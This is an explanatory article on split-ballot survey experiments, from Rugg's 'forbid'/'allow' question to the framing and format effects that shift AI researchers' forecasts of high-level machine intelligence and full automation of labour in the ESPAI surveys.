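# Split-ballot experiments and framing effects in surveys of AI experts

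## How a split ballot works: the "forbid" and "allow" experiment

A split ballot, or split sample, randomly assigns survey respondents to different versions of a question, so that researchers can attribute any difference in the answers beyond chance to the wording. Pollsters developed the method in the 1930s and 1940s, and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among AI researchers, has used it since 2016. In the 2023 round, researchers asked about "all tasks" gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans by 2047, while those asked about "all occupations" gave the same chance by 2116. Interpreting that gap requires some idea of how far wording can move answers, and the classic demonstration comes from an American poll about free speech.

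### Rugg's two questions

Donald Rugg described the experiment in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" They asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Anyone who would answer no to the first question should answer yes to the second. But 75% of the first half would not allow the speeches, while only 54% of the second half would forbid them, according to *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column by Kathy Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News.

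*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports 62% and 46% for the same experiment, compared with Frankovic's 75% and 54%. Frankovic's figures probably leave out people with no opinion, though neither source says so. The two pairs match if about 17% of the "allow" half and 15% of the "forbid" half were undecided, since 62 is 75% of about 83 and 46 is 54% of about 85. The gap is then 21 points among people with an opinion and 16 among all respondents.

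### Why the halves have to be random

Each respondent has two possible answers, one to the "allow" question and one to the "forbid" question, but the interviewer asks only one, chosen by coin toss. The toss is unrelated to the respondent's party, schooling, temper or any unrecorded trait, so the two halves of the sample would give the same answers to the same question, apart from chance differences. Any gap larger than chance would explain is therefore due to the wording. If interviewers chose the version themselves, they might use the gentler word with people who looked easily offended, and the gap would then also reflect differences between the two groups. The gap measures the average effect of the wording and doesn't show which people would have switched. Two separate polls with different wordings can't isolate the effect of wording this way, because the dates, interviewers and ways of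 finding respondents may also differ.

Assigning the two wordings at random is easy. Frankovic notes that Rugg could have had interviewers alternate the versions or flip a coin. Modern pollsters use the last digit of a phone number or let a computer assign them. But randomisation only makes the two halves comparable before anyone answers. If one wording leads more people to say "don't know", the people who do give an opinion in each half are no longer quite comparable, which is a reason to look at Rugg's 16-point gap as well as the 21-point one.

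The two versions must also differ in only one respect. A second difference, called a confound, could also explain the result. For example, a "no opinion" choice offered only in Rugg's "forbid" question would have been a confound, because offering that choice can change answers a great deal. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe experiments in which 30% of respondents gave views on proposed laws that few could have heard of, but 10% or fewer did so when the question offered "no opinion". A factorial design deals with confounds by varying each feature independently, so that researchers can separate the effects. In one experiment in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 151 participants considered barbecues in public parks under a "forbid" or an "allow" question, and were separately assigned at random to read strong or weak arguments. This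 produced four groups, and each comparison uses all of them.

Each respondent gets only one version because answering the first question would change the answer to the second. Asking everyone both versions would require fewer people, since each respondent would serve as their own comparison, but someone who has just told an interviewer that the speeches should not be allowed will probably notice that the "forbid" version means the same thing and try to be consistent. Such question-order effects can be large. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) reports a 1982 American survey in which 43.4% strongly favoured a year of compulsory national service for young men when that question came first, and 33.1% when it followed the same question about young women.

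A pollster also can't correct for the first question's effect on the second by subtracting a constant, because the effect can differ between respondents. Smith found that a question about admitting Russian reporters to the United States lowered support for sending American reporters to the Soviet Union only among people who opposed admitting the Russians. A pollster could ask everyone both versions in random order and analyse only the first answers, but that amounts to a split ballot, since the second answers go unused.

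### Framing effects and changes of meaning

A framing effect is a difference in answers between wordings that ask about the same thing. In the strict sense, the wordings are logically equivalent, as in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Klein and colleagues repeated. Participants read that a disease threatens 600 people and choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Participants lean towards the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and towards the gamble when they are described as deaths. The outcomes are identical under both descriptions, so the wording gives no good reason to choose differently.

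Other splits change what the question is about. For example, the number of rooms householders report depends on whether a kitchen counts as one. CBS News and *The New York Times* asked half a sample whether "the result of the war" in Iraq had been worth the costs and the other half whether "removing Saddam Hussein from power" had been. Frankovic reports that the second version drew more agreement early in the war. The same person could consistently agree with the second version and not the first, since they may value the removal of a dictator and deplore the war's other results. Question order is a separate issue, because the wording stays the same and only the neighbouring questions change.

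Rugg's two questions are nearly equivalent. Logically, a government that does not allow a speech forbids it, but in everyday use "allow" can carry a hint of approval, and a respondent who hears that hint is answering a slightly different question.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Two random halves never match exactly, so some gap would appear even if both heard the same words. The standard error of the difference measures the typical size of that accidental gap. For shares p₁ and p₂ in halves of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

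√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The accounts above do not include Rugg's sample sizes, so this illustration assumes 500 people in each half. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.54, the two terms are 0.000375 and 0.000497, and the square root of their sum, the standard error, is 0.0295, or about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed 21-point gap, from about 15 to 27 points. The lower pair of figures, 62% and 46%, gives an interval of about 10 to 22 points. With halves of that size, chance alone would be unlikely to produce either gap.

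Detecting a small gap takes far more people. Suppose the true gap is 5 points, opinion is near 50%, and the researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the experiment yields a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% level, the observed gap must reach 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors in total. The standard error can therefore be at most 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points. Near 50% the formula reduces to √(0.5/n), so each half of the sample needs about 1,570 people. A gap the size of Rugg's needs fewer than 80 per half. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the required sample, so a null result from a few hundred people rules out only large effects.

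### From Gallup to the General Social Survey

Other researchers also studied question wording in the 1940s. George Gallup's *Question Wording in Public Opinion Polls* came out in 1941, the same year as Rugg's paper, and Hadley Cantril's *Gauging public opinion* (1944), which reported studies from Princeton's Office of Public Opinion Research, had a chapter on wording. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a long series of split ballots, collected in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one of them, 59.6% of respondents agreed with a statement that blamed individuals more than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% of those given the opposite statement disagreed with it, as Kalton and Schuman relate. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out acquiescence.

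In the most famous later split, the two wordings differ in meaning. The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports that in 1985, 64.7% of the 762 people who heard "assistance to the poor" said too little, compared with 19.3% of the 719 who heard "welfare". By the formula above, the 95% interval for this 45-point gap is about 41 to 50 points.

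Smith then found that answers to the two versions tracked racial attitudes about equally closely, which counts against the popular theory that the gap arose because "welfare" is a code word for race. People who opposed welfare spending tended to think their own taxes were too high, but people who opposed spending on the poor did not. This suggests that "welfare" brings waste and cost to mind. The two halves of the sample therefore seem to have been judging somewhat different things, so it would be a mistake to call the whole 45-point gap a framing effect.

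The contrast does not extend to every pair of similar words. In June 2024 YouGov asked about half of 1,105 Americans about "government welfare" and the rest about "government assistance", and found no significant difference on any of its questions. "Government assistance" is vaguer than a phrase that mentions "the poor", and YouGov's questions differed from those in the GSS. With about 550 people per half, the experiment had 80% power only for gaps of about 8 points or more. It would very probably have detected a gap like the one in the GSS, but it might have missed a modest one.

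### Why people will "not allow" what they decline to "forbid"

Rugg's result has held up, though the size of the gap varies a lot. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. In the GSS of the same year, 19% would forbid marriages between black and white people and 32% would not allow them. But the wording made almost no difference in a 1989 GSS split on a speech by an "admitted communist", which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Frankovic, who collected these cases, suspected that the original question might get a different result today.

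A few years later, Klein and colleagues ran a larger replication of Rugg's experiment, as one of 13 experiments in 36 samples, 25 of them American, with 6,344 participants in all. They concluded that the original study had underestimated the effect. The size of the effect varied from sample to sample, though it made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or abroad. The Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman pooled all the forbid/allow research since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* and likewise found a large average effect with a huge variance. In *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) say the variance is so large that some new experiments should be expected to show the opposite effect.

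Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, cannot be the cause. It would raise the share who say "yes, forbid" and lower the share who say "no, do not allow", but Rugg found the opposite. People say no too often to both versions.

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Later researchers proposed more generally that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, so people with moderate or weak views avoid both. This is consistent with the variation between issues, since wording should sway fewer people on issues where most hold firm views. Holleman's pooled results also pointed to the strength of attitudes. But in ten experiments on what the answers mean to people, Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, found that extreme connotations account for only part of the gap, and that answers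 to "allow" questions have vaguer meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. Kamoen and colleagues found the same tendency to answer no with much milder words. In twelve split ballots on how people rate texts, readers judged a text more personal when the question asked whether it was impersonal, by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The pattern appeared for five of their thirteen pairs of adjectives.

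Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested whether the choice of verb changes people's opinions or only how they report them. Two experiments, on the environment and on ethnic groups, examined how answers to the questions correlated, and found that "forbid" and "allow" questions measured the same attitude. If that holds generally, the two halves of Rugg's sample held much the same views on speeches against democracy, and the verb shifted the threshold for answering yes.

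### Which wording measures opinion better

A split ballot cannot show whether 75% or 54% better reflects what Americans thought in Rugg's day. As Kalton and Schuman put it, the method tests consistency but does not establish validity. It can therefore show that answers are sensitive to wording, but it usually cannot identify the best question.

When a survey asks about facts, researchers can tell which way of asking is more accurate by checking the answers against an outside source. One validity study compared ways of asking people about a past charge of drunken driving. With ordinary methods, an average of 48% failed to report it. The figure fell to 35% when a random device chose which question each respondent answered, so that the interviewer could not tell which question an answer referred to.

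Opinions have no such record, so researchers usually check which version of a question relates to other answers as theory predicts. Smith preferred "poor" to "welfare" because it was more strongly associated with political outlook and views on redistribution in 18 of 21 comparisons. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to measure support for the welfare state in general, but weaker if the aim is to learn how voters would receive a bill with "welfare" in its title. Kalton and Schuman add that when data don't fit a theory in social science, the theory is as likely to be at fault as the question.

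Reliability, the degree to which a question gives stable results, is easier to establish. Saris and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, developed a method for comparing the reliability and validity of question forms, and found agree/disagree statements containing "not" less reliable than those without it. For Rugg's pair, Holleman's work on the meanings of the answers supports using "forbid", since "allow" questions were a less homogeneous measure of the underlying attitude. This is a reason to prefer "forbid" when comparing groups of people, but it does not make 54% the true share of Americans who wanted the speeches stopped, because a question can give stable results even if the point at which answers change from yes to no is arbitrary.

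## Asking for a date or asking for a probability

One split in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI changes only the form of the answer, whereas Rugg's experiment changed a verb. Half the respondents state a probability for each of three dates, and the other half state a date for each of three probabilities. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way, but in 2023 the two halves' dates for a 50% chance of the same event were 17 years apart.

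### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 the organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 researchers, but 1,607 of the emails could not be delivered. Of those reached, 2,778 people, or 15%, replied (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid respondents $50 after a pilot in which payment raised the response rate.

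A 15% response rate can introduce bias. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations, for example, replied at 69% of the overall rate. Such bias could shift every forecast in the survey, but it can't explain a gap between two formats, because the organisers assigned the formats to respondents at random.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, most questions went to a random 5–50% of respondents, which let the organisers cover more topics in a short survey. Each person estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, so each task received about 250 estimates. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so the small numbers were not a sign that people had skipped questions, as some critics thought. To avoid confusion, the survey used the same format for each respondent throughout, asking either for dates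 or for probabilities.

### Even odds in 17 years or in 34

The main timing question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. (Other milestones used 50 years in place of 40. An earlier round introduced the 40 by mistake, and the organisers kept it for consistency.)

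In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years for the 837 people given fixed years and in 17 years for the 875 given fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues also found later forecasts under fixed years in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap is larger than the survey's most widely noticed change, a 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. But that drop does not depend on mixing the formats. Among fixed-probabilities respondents alone, the average date for a 50% chance, after trimming extreme answers, came 12.5 years closer (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

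These forecasts come from curves that the organisers fitted to the answers, but the raw answers conflict too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, gives the median answer to each question:

| Format | Median answers for HLMI |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
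| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

The group asked for a date put even odds at 20 years, while the group asked for a probability gave the same 20 years a 30% chance. Individuals differ by far more. Within the group asked for a probability, the middle 70% of answers for 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. Combining the answers into a headline forecast largely averages out these individual differences but not the effect of the question format.

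The gap also appears for specific jobs, so it is not limited to broad, vaguely defined events like HLMI. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% point at 2043 or sooner. For 2073, the median fixed-years answer was 90%, and at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the probability to reach 90% before then.

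### From three answers to a curve

Three pairs of years and probabilities don't say what a respondent thinks about any other year, and the two formats produce pairs at different points. To combine them, the organisers turn each person's answers into a cumulative curve, which shows for every year the probability that the event has happened by then. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, in which two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine the whole curve. For each person they choose the gamma curve closest to the three points. They then average the N individual curves at each time t:

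F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

Suppose one respondent expects even odds in 10 years and another in 100. For simplicity, suppose both curves have a shape of 1, so Fᵢ(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the time at which that person's curve reaches 50%. At 26 years the first curve is at 83.5% and the second at 16.5%, which average to 50%. The combined forecast is therefore 26 years, although the average of the two dates is 55. Averaging the curves gives the person with the earlier date more influence on the midpoint, because the other person's curve is still low and fairly flat then.

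Averaging respondents' probability curves also limits the effect of people who answer "never", which the organisers coded as 100,000,000 years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Four answers of "never" among 875 would produce that mean. If the curves are averaged instead, four people whose curves stay at zero lower the result by less than half a percentage point.

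A gamma curve cannot always pass through all three points, because it has only two adjustable parameters. If it reaches 10% in year 5 and 50% in year 20, it has to reach 90% in about year 53. That fits the median answers in the table well, but not those of someone who answers 5, 20 and 150 years, because the curve would give more than 99.9% by year 150, where the respondent said 90%. Adamczewski found a similar real case, in which a respondent's 90% at 150 years became 99.98%.

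Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through every point exactly, and the combined forecast hardly moved. Most of the gamma fits had been acceptable, and each bad one counts for only a tiny part of the average, though he says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. The raw medians already put even odds at 20 years in one group and 40 in the other, so the curve fitting did not create the gap between formats.

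### A survey on subjective experience

A later survey used the same split and got a different result. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when there would be an AI system with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They drew the researchers at random from ESPAI's 2023 mailing list, so the two surveys sampled much the same population.

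Researchers given fixed dates put the median chance that such a system already existed at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those given fixed probabilities answered 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. As in ESPAI, fixed dates produced a lower chance for 2100. The difference was larger among the public, who gave a 60% chance by 2100 under fixed dates but a 90% chance by 2075 under fixed probabilities.

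At the near end the order reverses. Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers, abandoning their original plan to use the gamma because it could not match all three points. The average curves for the researchers cross between 2040 and 2050:

| Year | Fixed dates | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% |

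The date for even odds did not differ significantly between formats (p = 0.88, researchers and public combined) because the curves cross near 50%. Fixed dates made the forecast flatter without making it later overall. The flatter forecast may be partly due to the inclusion of the present year among the fixed dates, which prompted many people to assign some probability to an event having already happened. Respondents given fixed probabilities could express that only by typing a current or past year.

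The survey also asked respondents to guess what the typical AI expert would say. Researchers given fixed dates gave a median guess of 50% for 2034, while those given fixed probabilities gave a median guess of about 2050 for when experts would reach 50%. The fixed-dates group's guess was therefore about 15 years earlier, the opposite of ESPAI's pattern. But people also tend to write "50%" when they have no idea, and the actual median for 2034 was 25%.

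### What could cause the gap

People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and the fixed-years question shows respondents three dates. Respondents gave HLMI a 30% chance by the middle date, 20 years, and gave the automation of all occupations only 2%. If they had taken the middle date as the natural place for even odds, they would have given HLMI 50%, matching the fixed-probabilities group, and there would have been no gap. They did give 50% at the middle date for retail salespeople, so anchoring may play some part. A proper test would offer different dates to different people, say 10, 20 and 40 years to some and 25, 50 and 100 to others. ESPAI offered the same dates to everyone who got a given question in this format.

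Rounding cannot be the main cause of the difference. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% to its questions about human extinction stand for tiny fractions of a percent. But if half of the fixed-years group had rounded their HLMI answers in the same way, writing 0% when they meant 0.5%, the group's average would be only a quarter of a point too low, while the medians for 20 years differ by 20 points.

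The fixed-probabilities group gave earlier dates, although its answers ought to have been free to stray very late, since years have no upper limit and probabilities stop at 100%. A more serious problem with asking for years is that respondents have no natural way to express doubt about whether the event will happen at all. Someone who sees a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives has no year to enter for 90%. They can type "never", but the mean of 457,000 years suggests that only about four people did. With fixed years, the same person can enter a fairly low probability for every date.

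The subjective-experience survey allows a rough check of this idea. Its fixed-probabilities version did not accept "never" as an answer, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. But all respondents were then asked separately for the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. The researchers' average answer was 29%, which implies a 71% chance that one eventually will. The fixed-dates curve is below that limit in 2100, at 66%, but the fixed-probabilities curve is already above it, at 77%. The comparison is loose because the 29% is an average over both groups, but it suggests that fixed probabilities overstate the chances for distant dates. This can't fully explain the difference between formats in ESPAI, which appears even in the dates when the chance reaches 10%.

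Overconfidence would have a similar effect. When people give a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, they usually make it too narrow, and the years they give for 10% and 90% are the ends of such a range. A range that is too narrow makes the curve too steep but doesn't move its middle. This fits the crossing curves for subjective experience but not the curves for HLMI, where the middle moved.

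Some fixed-years respondents may also have misread the question. The three probabilities should be cumulative, so that the figure for 40 years includes the first 20. Across all the timing questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues threw out answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities. They also discarded some sets of answers that added up to 100, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Both errors would be expected if people were dividing the future into periods and giving each a separate probability.

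These filters would miss some misreadings. A person who thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 30% in the twenty after that should answer 20%, 50% and 80%. If they write 20%, 30% and 30%, the answers look valid, but the organisers record a much later forecast than the person intended. This error makes fixed-years forecasts later, so it could help explain the gap. It might also explain why the gap at 50% disappeared in the subjective-experience survey, which asked how likely it was that a system "will exist in 2034", a phrase that is hard to read as a period. However, the number of such answers left in the ESPAI data is unknown, and the two surveys differ in many other ways.

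The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the two question formats equal weight because the survey's organisers do not know whether one is more accurate. The published date of 2047 for a 50% chance of HLMI depends on that choice. It would have been 2040 if they had used only the fixed-probability answers, or 2057 with only the fixed-year answers.

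### What later events can show

In principle, events will show which format gives more accurate forecasts. With both formats combined, the 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years. The question gave as examples the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The milestone required AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans", so whether the proof meets the exact wording depends on what people contributed. The proof came about 24 years before the date at which the combined forecast reached 50%.

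That seems to be weak evidence in favour of fixed probabilities, the format that generally gives earlier dates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fixed-probabilities group had given the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and the fixed-years group had given it 5%. Its arrival would then favour the first group by only two to one, and both groups would have been badly surprised.

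Adding more successes to the list would not help much, because a list of milestones that AI has already reached leaves out the forecasts that were too early. Those forecasts show up as overdue milestones, and few of the dates forecast in 2023 have passed yet. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks, reached or not, and compare each format's probability for the same date with what had happened by then. No one seems to have published such a score for ESPAI that separates the formats.

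Even a score covering all 39 tasks would rest on less evidence than that number suggests, because the outcomes are far from independent. One general advance in language models can bring a dozen milestones within reach at once. It is also hard to tell when a task became feasible. The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows only that the milestone came no later than that day, and a task nobody has demonstrated may have been feasible for some time.

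Waiting to see when HLMI arrives will be a slow way to tell which format gives more accurate forecasts. The median fixed-years answer gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2033, while a gamma curve fitted to the median years the other group gave for 10% and 50% puts the chance at about 24%. If HLMI has not arrived by then, the fixed-years forecast will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the other forecast 76%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of fixed years.

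## Tasks or occupations: why the forecasts differ by about 70 years

Changing the answer format moved the HLMI forecast by 17 years. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" produces a gap about four times as large, which appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since announced the results of the 2024 round, which AI Impacts had promised in October 2025. The rest of the title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that forecasts moved earlier again, but the announcement gives no year for either question, so the dates below come from the three earlier rounds.

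### Two definitions and their dates

HLMI has arrived when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other milestone, full automation of labour (FAOL), has arrived when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

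Grace and colleagues report these combined forecasts:

| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

(For 2016, the appendix gives 2138 instead of 2136.) In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and their context.

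### The gap in the raw answers

Curve fitting does not create this gap either. Adamczewski gives the median answers for 2023 before any processing:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
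| Chance by the last date offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

The two groups' answers overlap, but those for FAOL are much later. For a 50% probability, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. With hundreds of people in each group, a difference that large is not due to chance.

The exact year 2116 is less certain than the gap. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave no FAOL probabilities for dates after 2073, and their average for 2073 was only 25%. Their curves after 2073 therefore depend on the shape of the gamma distribution. When Adamczewski reran the published method, the 50% point was 2110 and the 80% point was 2843, a date that is weak evidence of what anyone believed.

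The combined curves also make the groups look closer at the early end than they are. In 2023, the combined forecasts for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, although the median answers were 5 years for HLMI and 40 for FAOL. A minority who expect FAOL soon pull up the average, so the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12%, while the median was 2%.

### Whether the questions describe one event

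If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation consists of tasks, then machines can do every occupation. HLMI would then guarantee FAOL, and for any year t

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

FAOL could not come later than HLMI, though it could come earlier, since some tasks are not part of any job. Yet the forecasts put FAOL decades after HLMI. Grace and colleagues are more cautious, writing that HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already happened or is at least close.

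A machine-learning researcher may well read "task" as a bounded problem with a clear measure of success, which is how the field normally uses the word. On that reading, HLMI would still leave much of an occupation's work undone. A hospital might have a machine for every step of a surgeon's work and still need someone to notice that the plan has gone wrong and to answer for the result. Noticing and replanning are arguably tasks too, and the HLMI definition covers every task, but a respondent who reads the word narrowly may not count them.

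Even so, a lag of 70 years is hard to believe. Research and engineering also consist of tasks, so after HLMI, machines would be doing most of the work of automating whatever was left. The respondents seem to agree when a question connects HLMI to the automation of occupations. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked people to assume HLMI exists and say how likely it is that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years. The median answer was 60%, which people would not give if they expected many occupations to stay out of reach for most of a century after HLMI.

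Respondents also seem not to have taken "every task" literally. The people who answered about FAOL also gave dates for four single occupations, and the combined forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the one for HLMI. The forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, at 27 years, is also three years later than HLMI, though that case is arguable because HLMI requires machines only to beat human workers, who had not solved these problems. But surgery and AI research are plainly things human workers do, so either the HLMI forecast is too early for its definition or the forecasts for those two jobs are too late.

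### What else differs between the questions

The comparison is confounded because the wording of the milestone is only one of several differences. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences in the survey.

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse should therefore give later dates for FAOL. The averages allow a rough limit on how much this can explain. If the two milestones are the same event and d is the chance of a major disruption, then

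P(FAOL) ≥ (1 − d) × P(HLMI, given no disruption)

The mean chance within ten years was 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI. For the assumption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to expect, on average, at least about a two-in-three chance of major disruption to science within a decade (d ≥ 0.67). Some may be that pessimistic, but the average AI researcher is very unlikely to be.

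The two groups also differed in what they were asked just before the main question. The FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. This nearly answered the FAOL question, because full automation cannot happen until the last occupation is automated. The HLMI group was not prompted to think about the hardest case.

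People tend to misjudge the chance that several things will all happen. Suppose ten difficult occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by some date, independently of one another. The chance that all ten are is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real occupations are not independent, since one advance could make several automatable, but the chance for all of them is still lower than for any one. Working through examples may remind people of this. If so, the list of occupations corrects a mistake that the HLMI group makes, and the later date is the more considered one. But naming an occupation that is hard to automate could equally fix attention on it and make the forecast too late.

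There is slight evidence that the named occupation matters. Between 2022 and 2023, the trimmed average date for even odds came about 32 years closer for the last occupation and 38 years closer for FAOL, but only 12 years closer for HLMI. The similarity between the first two shifts may mean little, though, because distant dates have more room to move. The list cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents already give later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI when they consider those occupations one at a time.

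The choice of dates cannot be the main cause. In the fixed-years format, the last date was 50 years away for FAOL (AI Impacts questionnaire, 2022) and 40 years away for HLMI. But the medians already differ at 20 years, a date both groups saw, and people in the fixed-probabilities format saw no dates.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible misreadings, based on testing the questions. One is that some people may take FAOL to require that employers actually adopt the machines, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. This probably deserves some weight, since "occupation" brings to mind licences, unions and customers, and "full automation of labour" sounds like a description of an economy. The survey has no follow-up question to show how many people read it this way.

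The other suggested misreading is that people include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) might encourage that. This would explain why surgeons come after HLMI. But AI researchers, who do almost no physical work, come later still, and truck drivers come well before both. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and then healthcare. Most of these respondents do not seem to have seen robotics as the last obstacle.

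On this evidence, the most likely causes are that respondents read "every task" loosely, were prompted to think about the hardest occupations, and to some extent confused feasibility with adoption. How much each contributes is unknown.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial design could test why the forecasts differ. It would use one neutral name for the milestone and the same dates throughout, and vary four features independently: whether the definition mentions tasks or occupations, whether the assumption about science appears, whether respondents first consider specific examples, and whether an extra sentence says that physical work counts and adoption does not. The examples would have to be the same in the task and occupation versions, or they would introduce a new confound.

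That makes 16 versions, but the groups need not be large because every respondent helps to estimate every effect. The two questions drew 2,488 answers in 2023. If half of those people gave probabilities for fixed dates, each comparison would be between two groups of about 622. If answers for 20 years have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error would be 30 × √(2/622), or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 3.3 points either way. The gap to be explained is 22 points, between mean answers of 34.7% and 12.3%.

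The experiment could also show whether one feature changes the effect of another, such as whether the list of examples delays the forecast date for tasks more than the date for occupations. Those estimates would be half as precise, with intervals of about 6.7 points either way, but still precise enough to detect a large effect.

AI Impacts has kept almost all its questions identical from round to round to track changes in opinion. This is sensible, but it also repeats the same confounds in every round. AI Impacts could preserve the trend by giving the old wording to part of the sample and the 16 versions to the rest.

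### A third estimate from past progress

The survey also provides an indirect way to estimate a date. It asked people which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how many years, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Dividing the years by the fraction gives a projection. For example, someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would project 20 years in total, with 15 remaining. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

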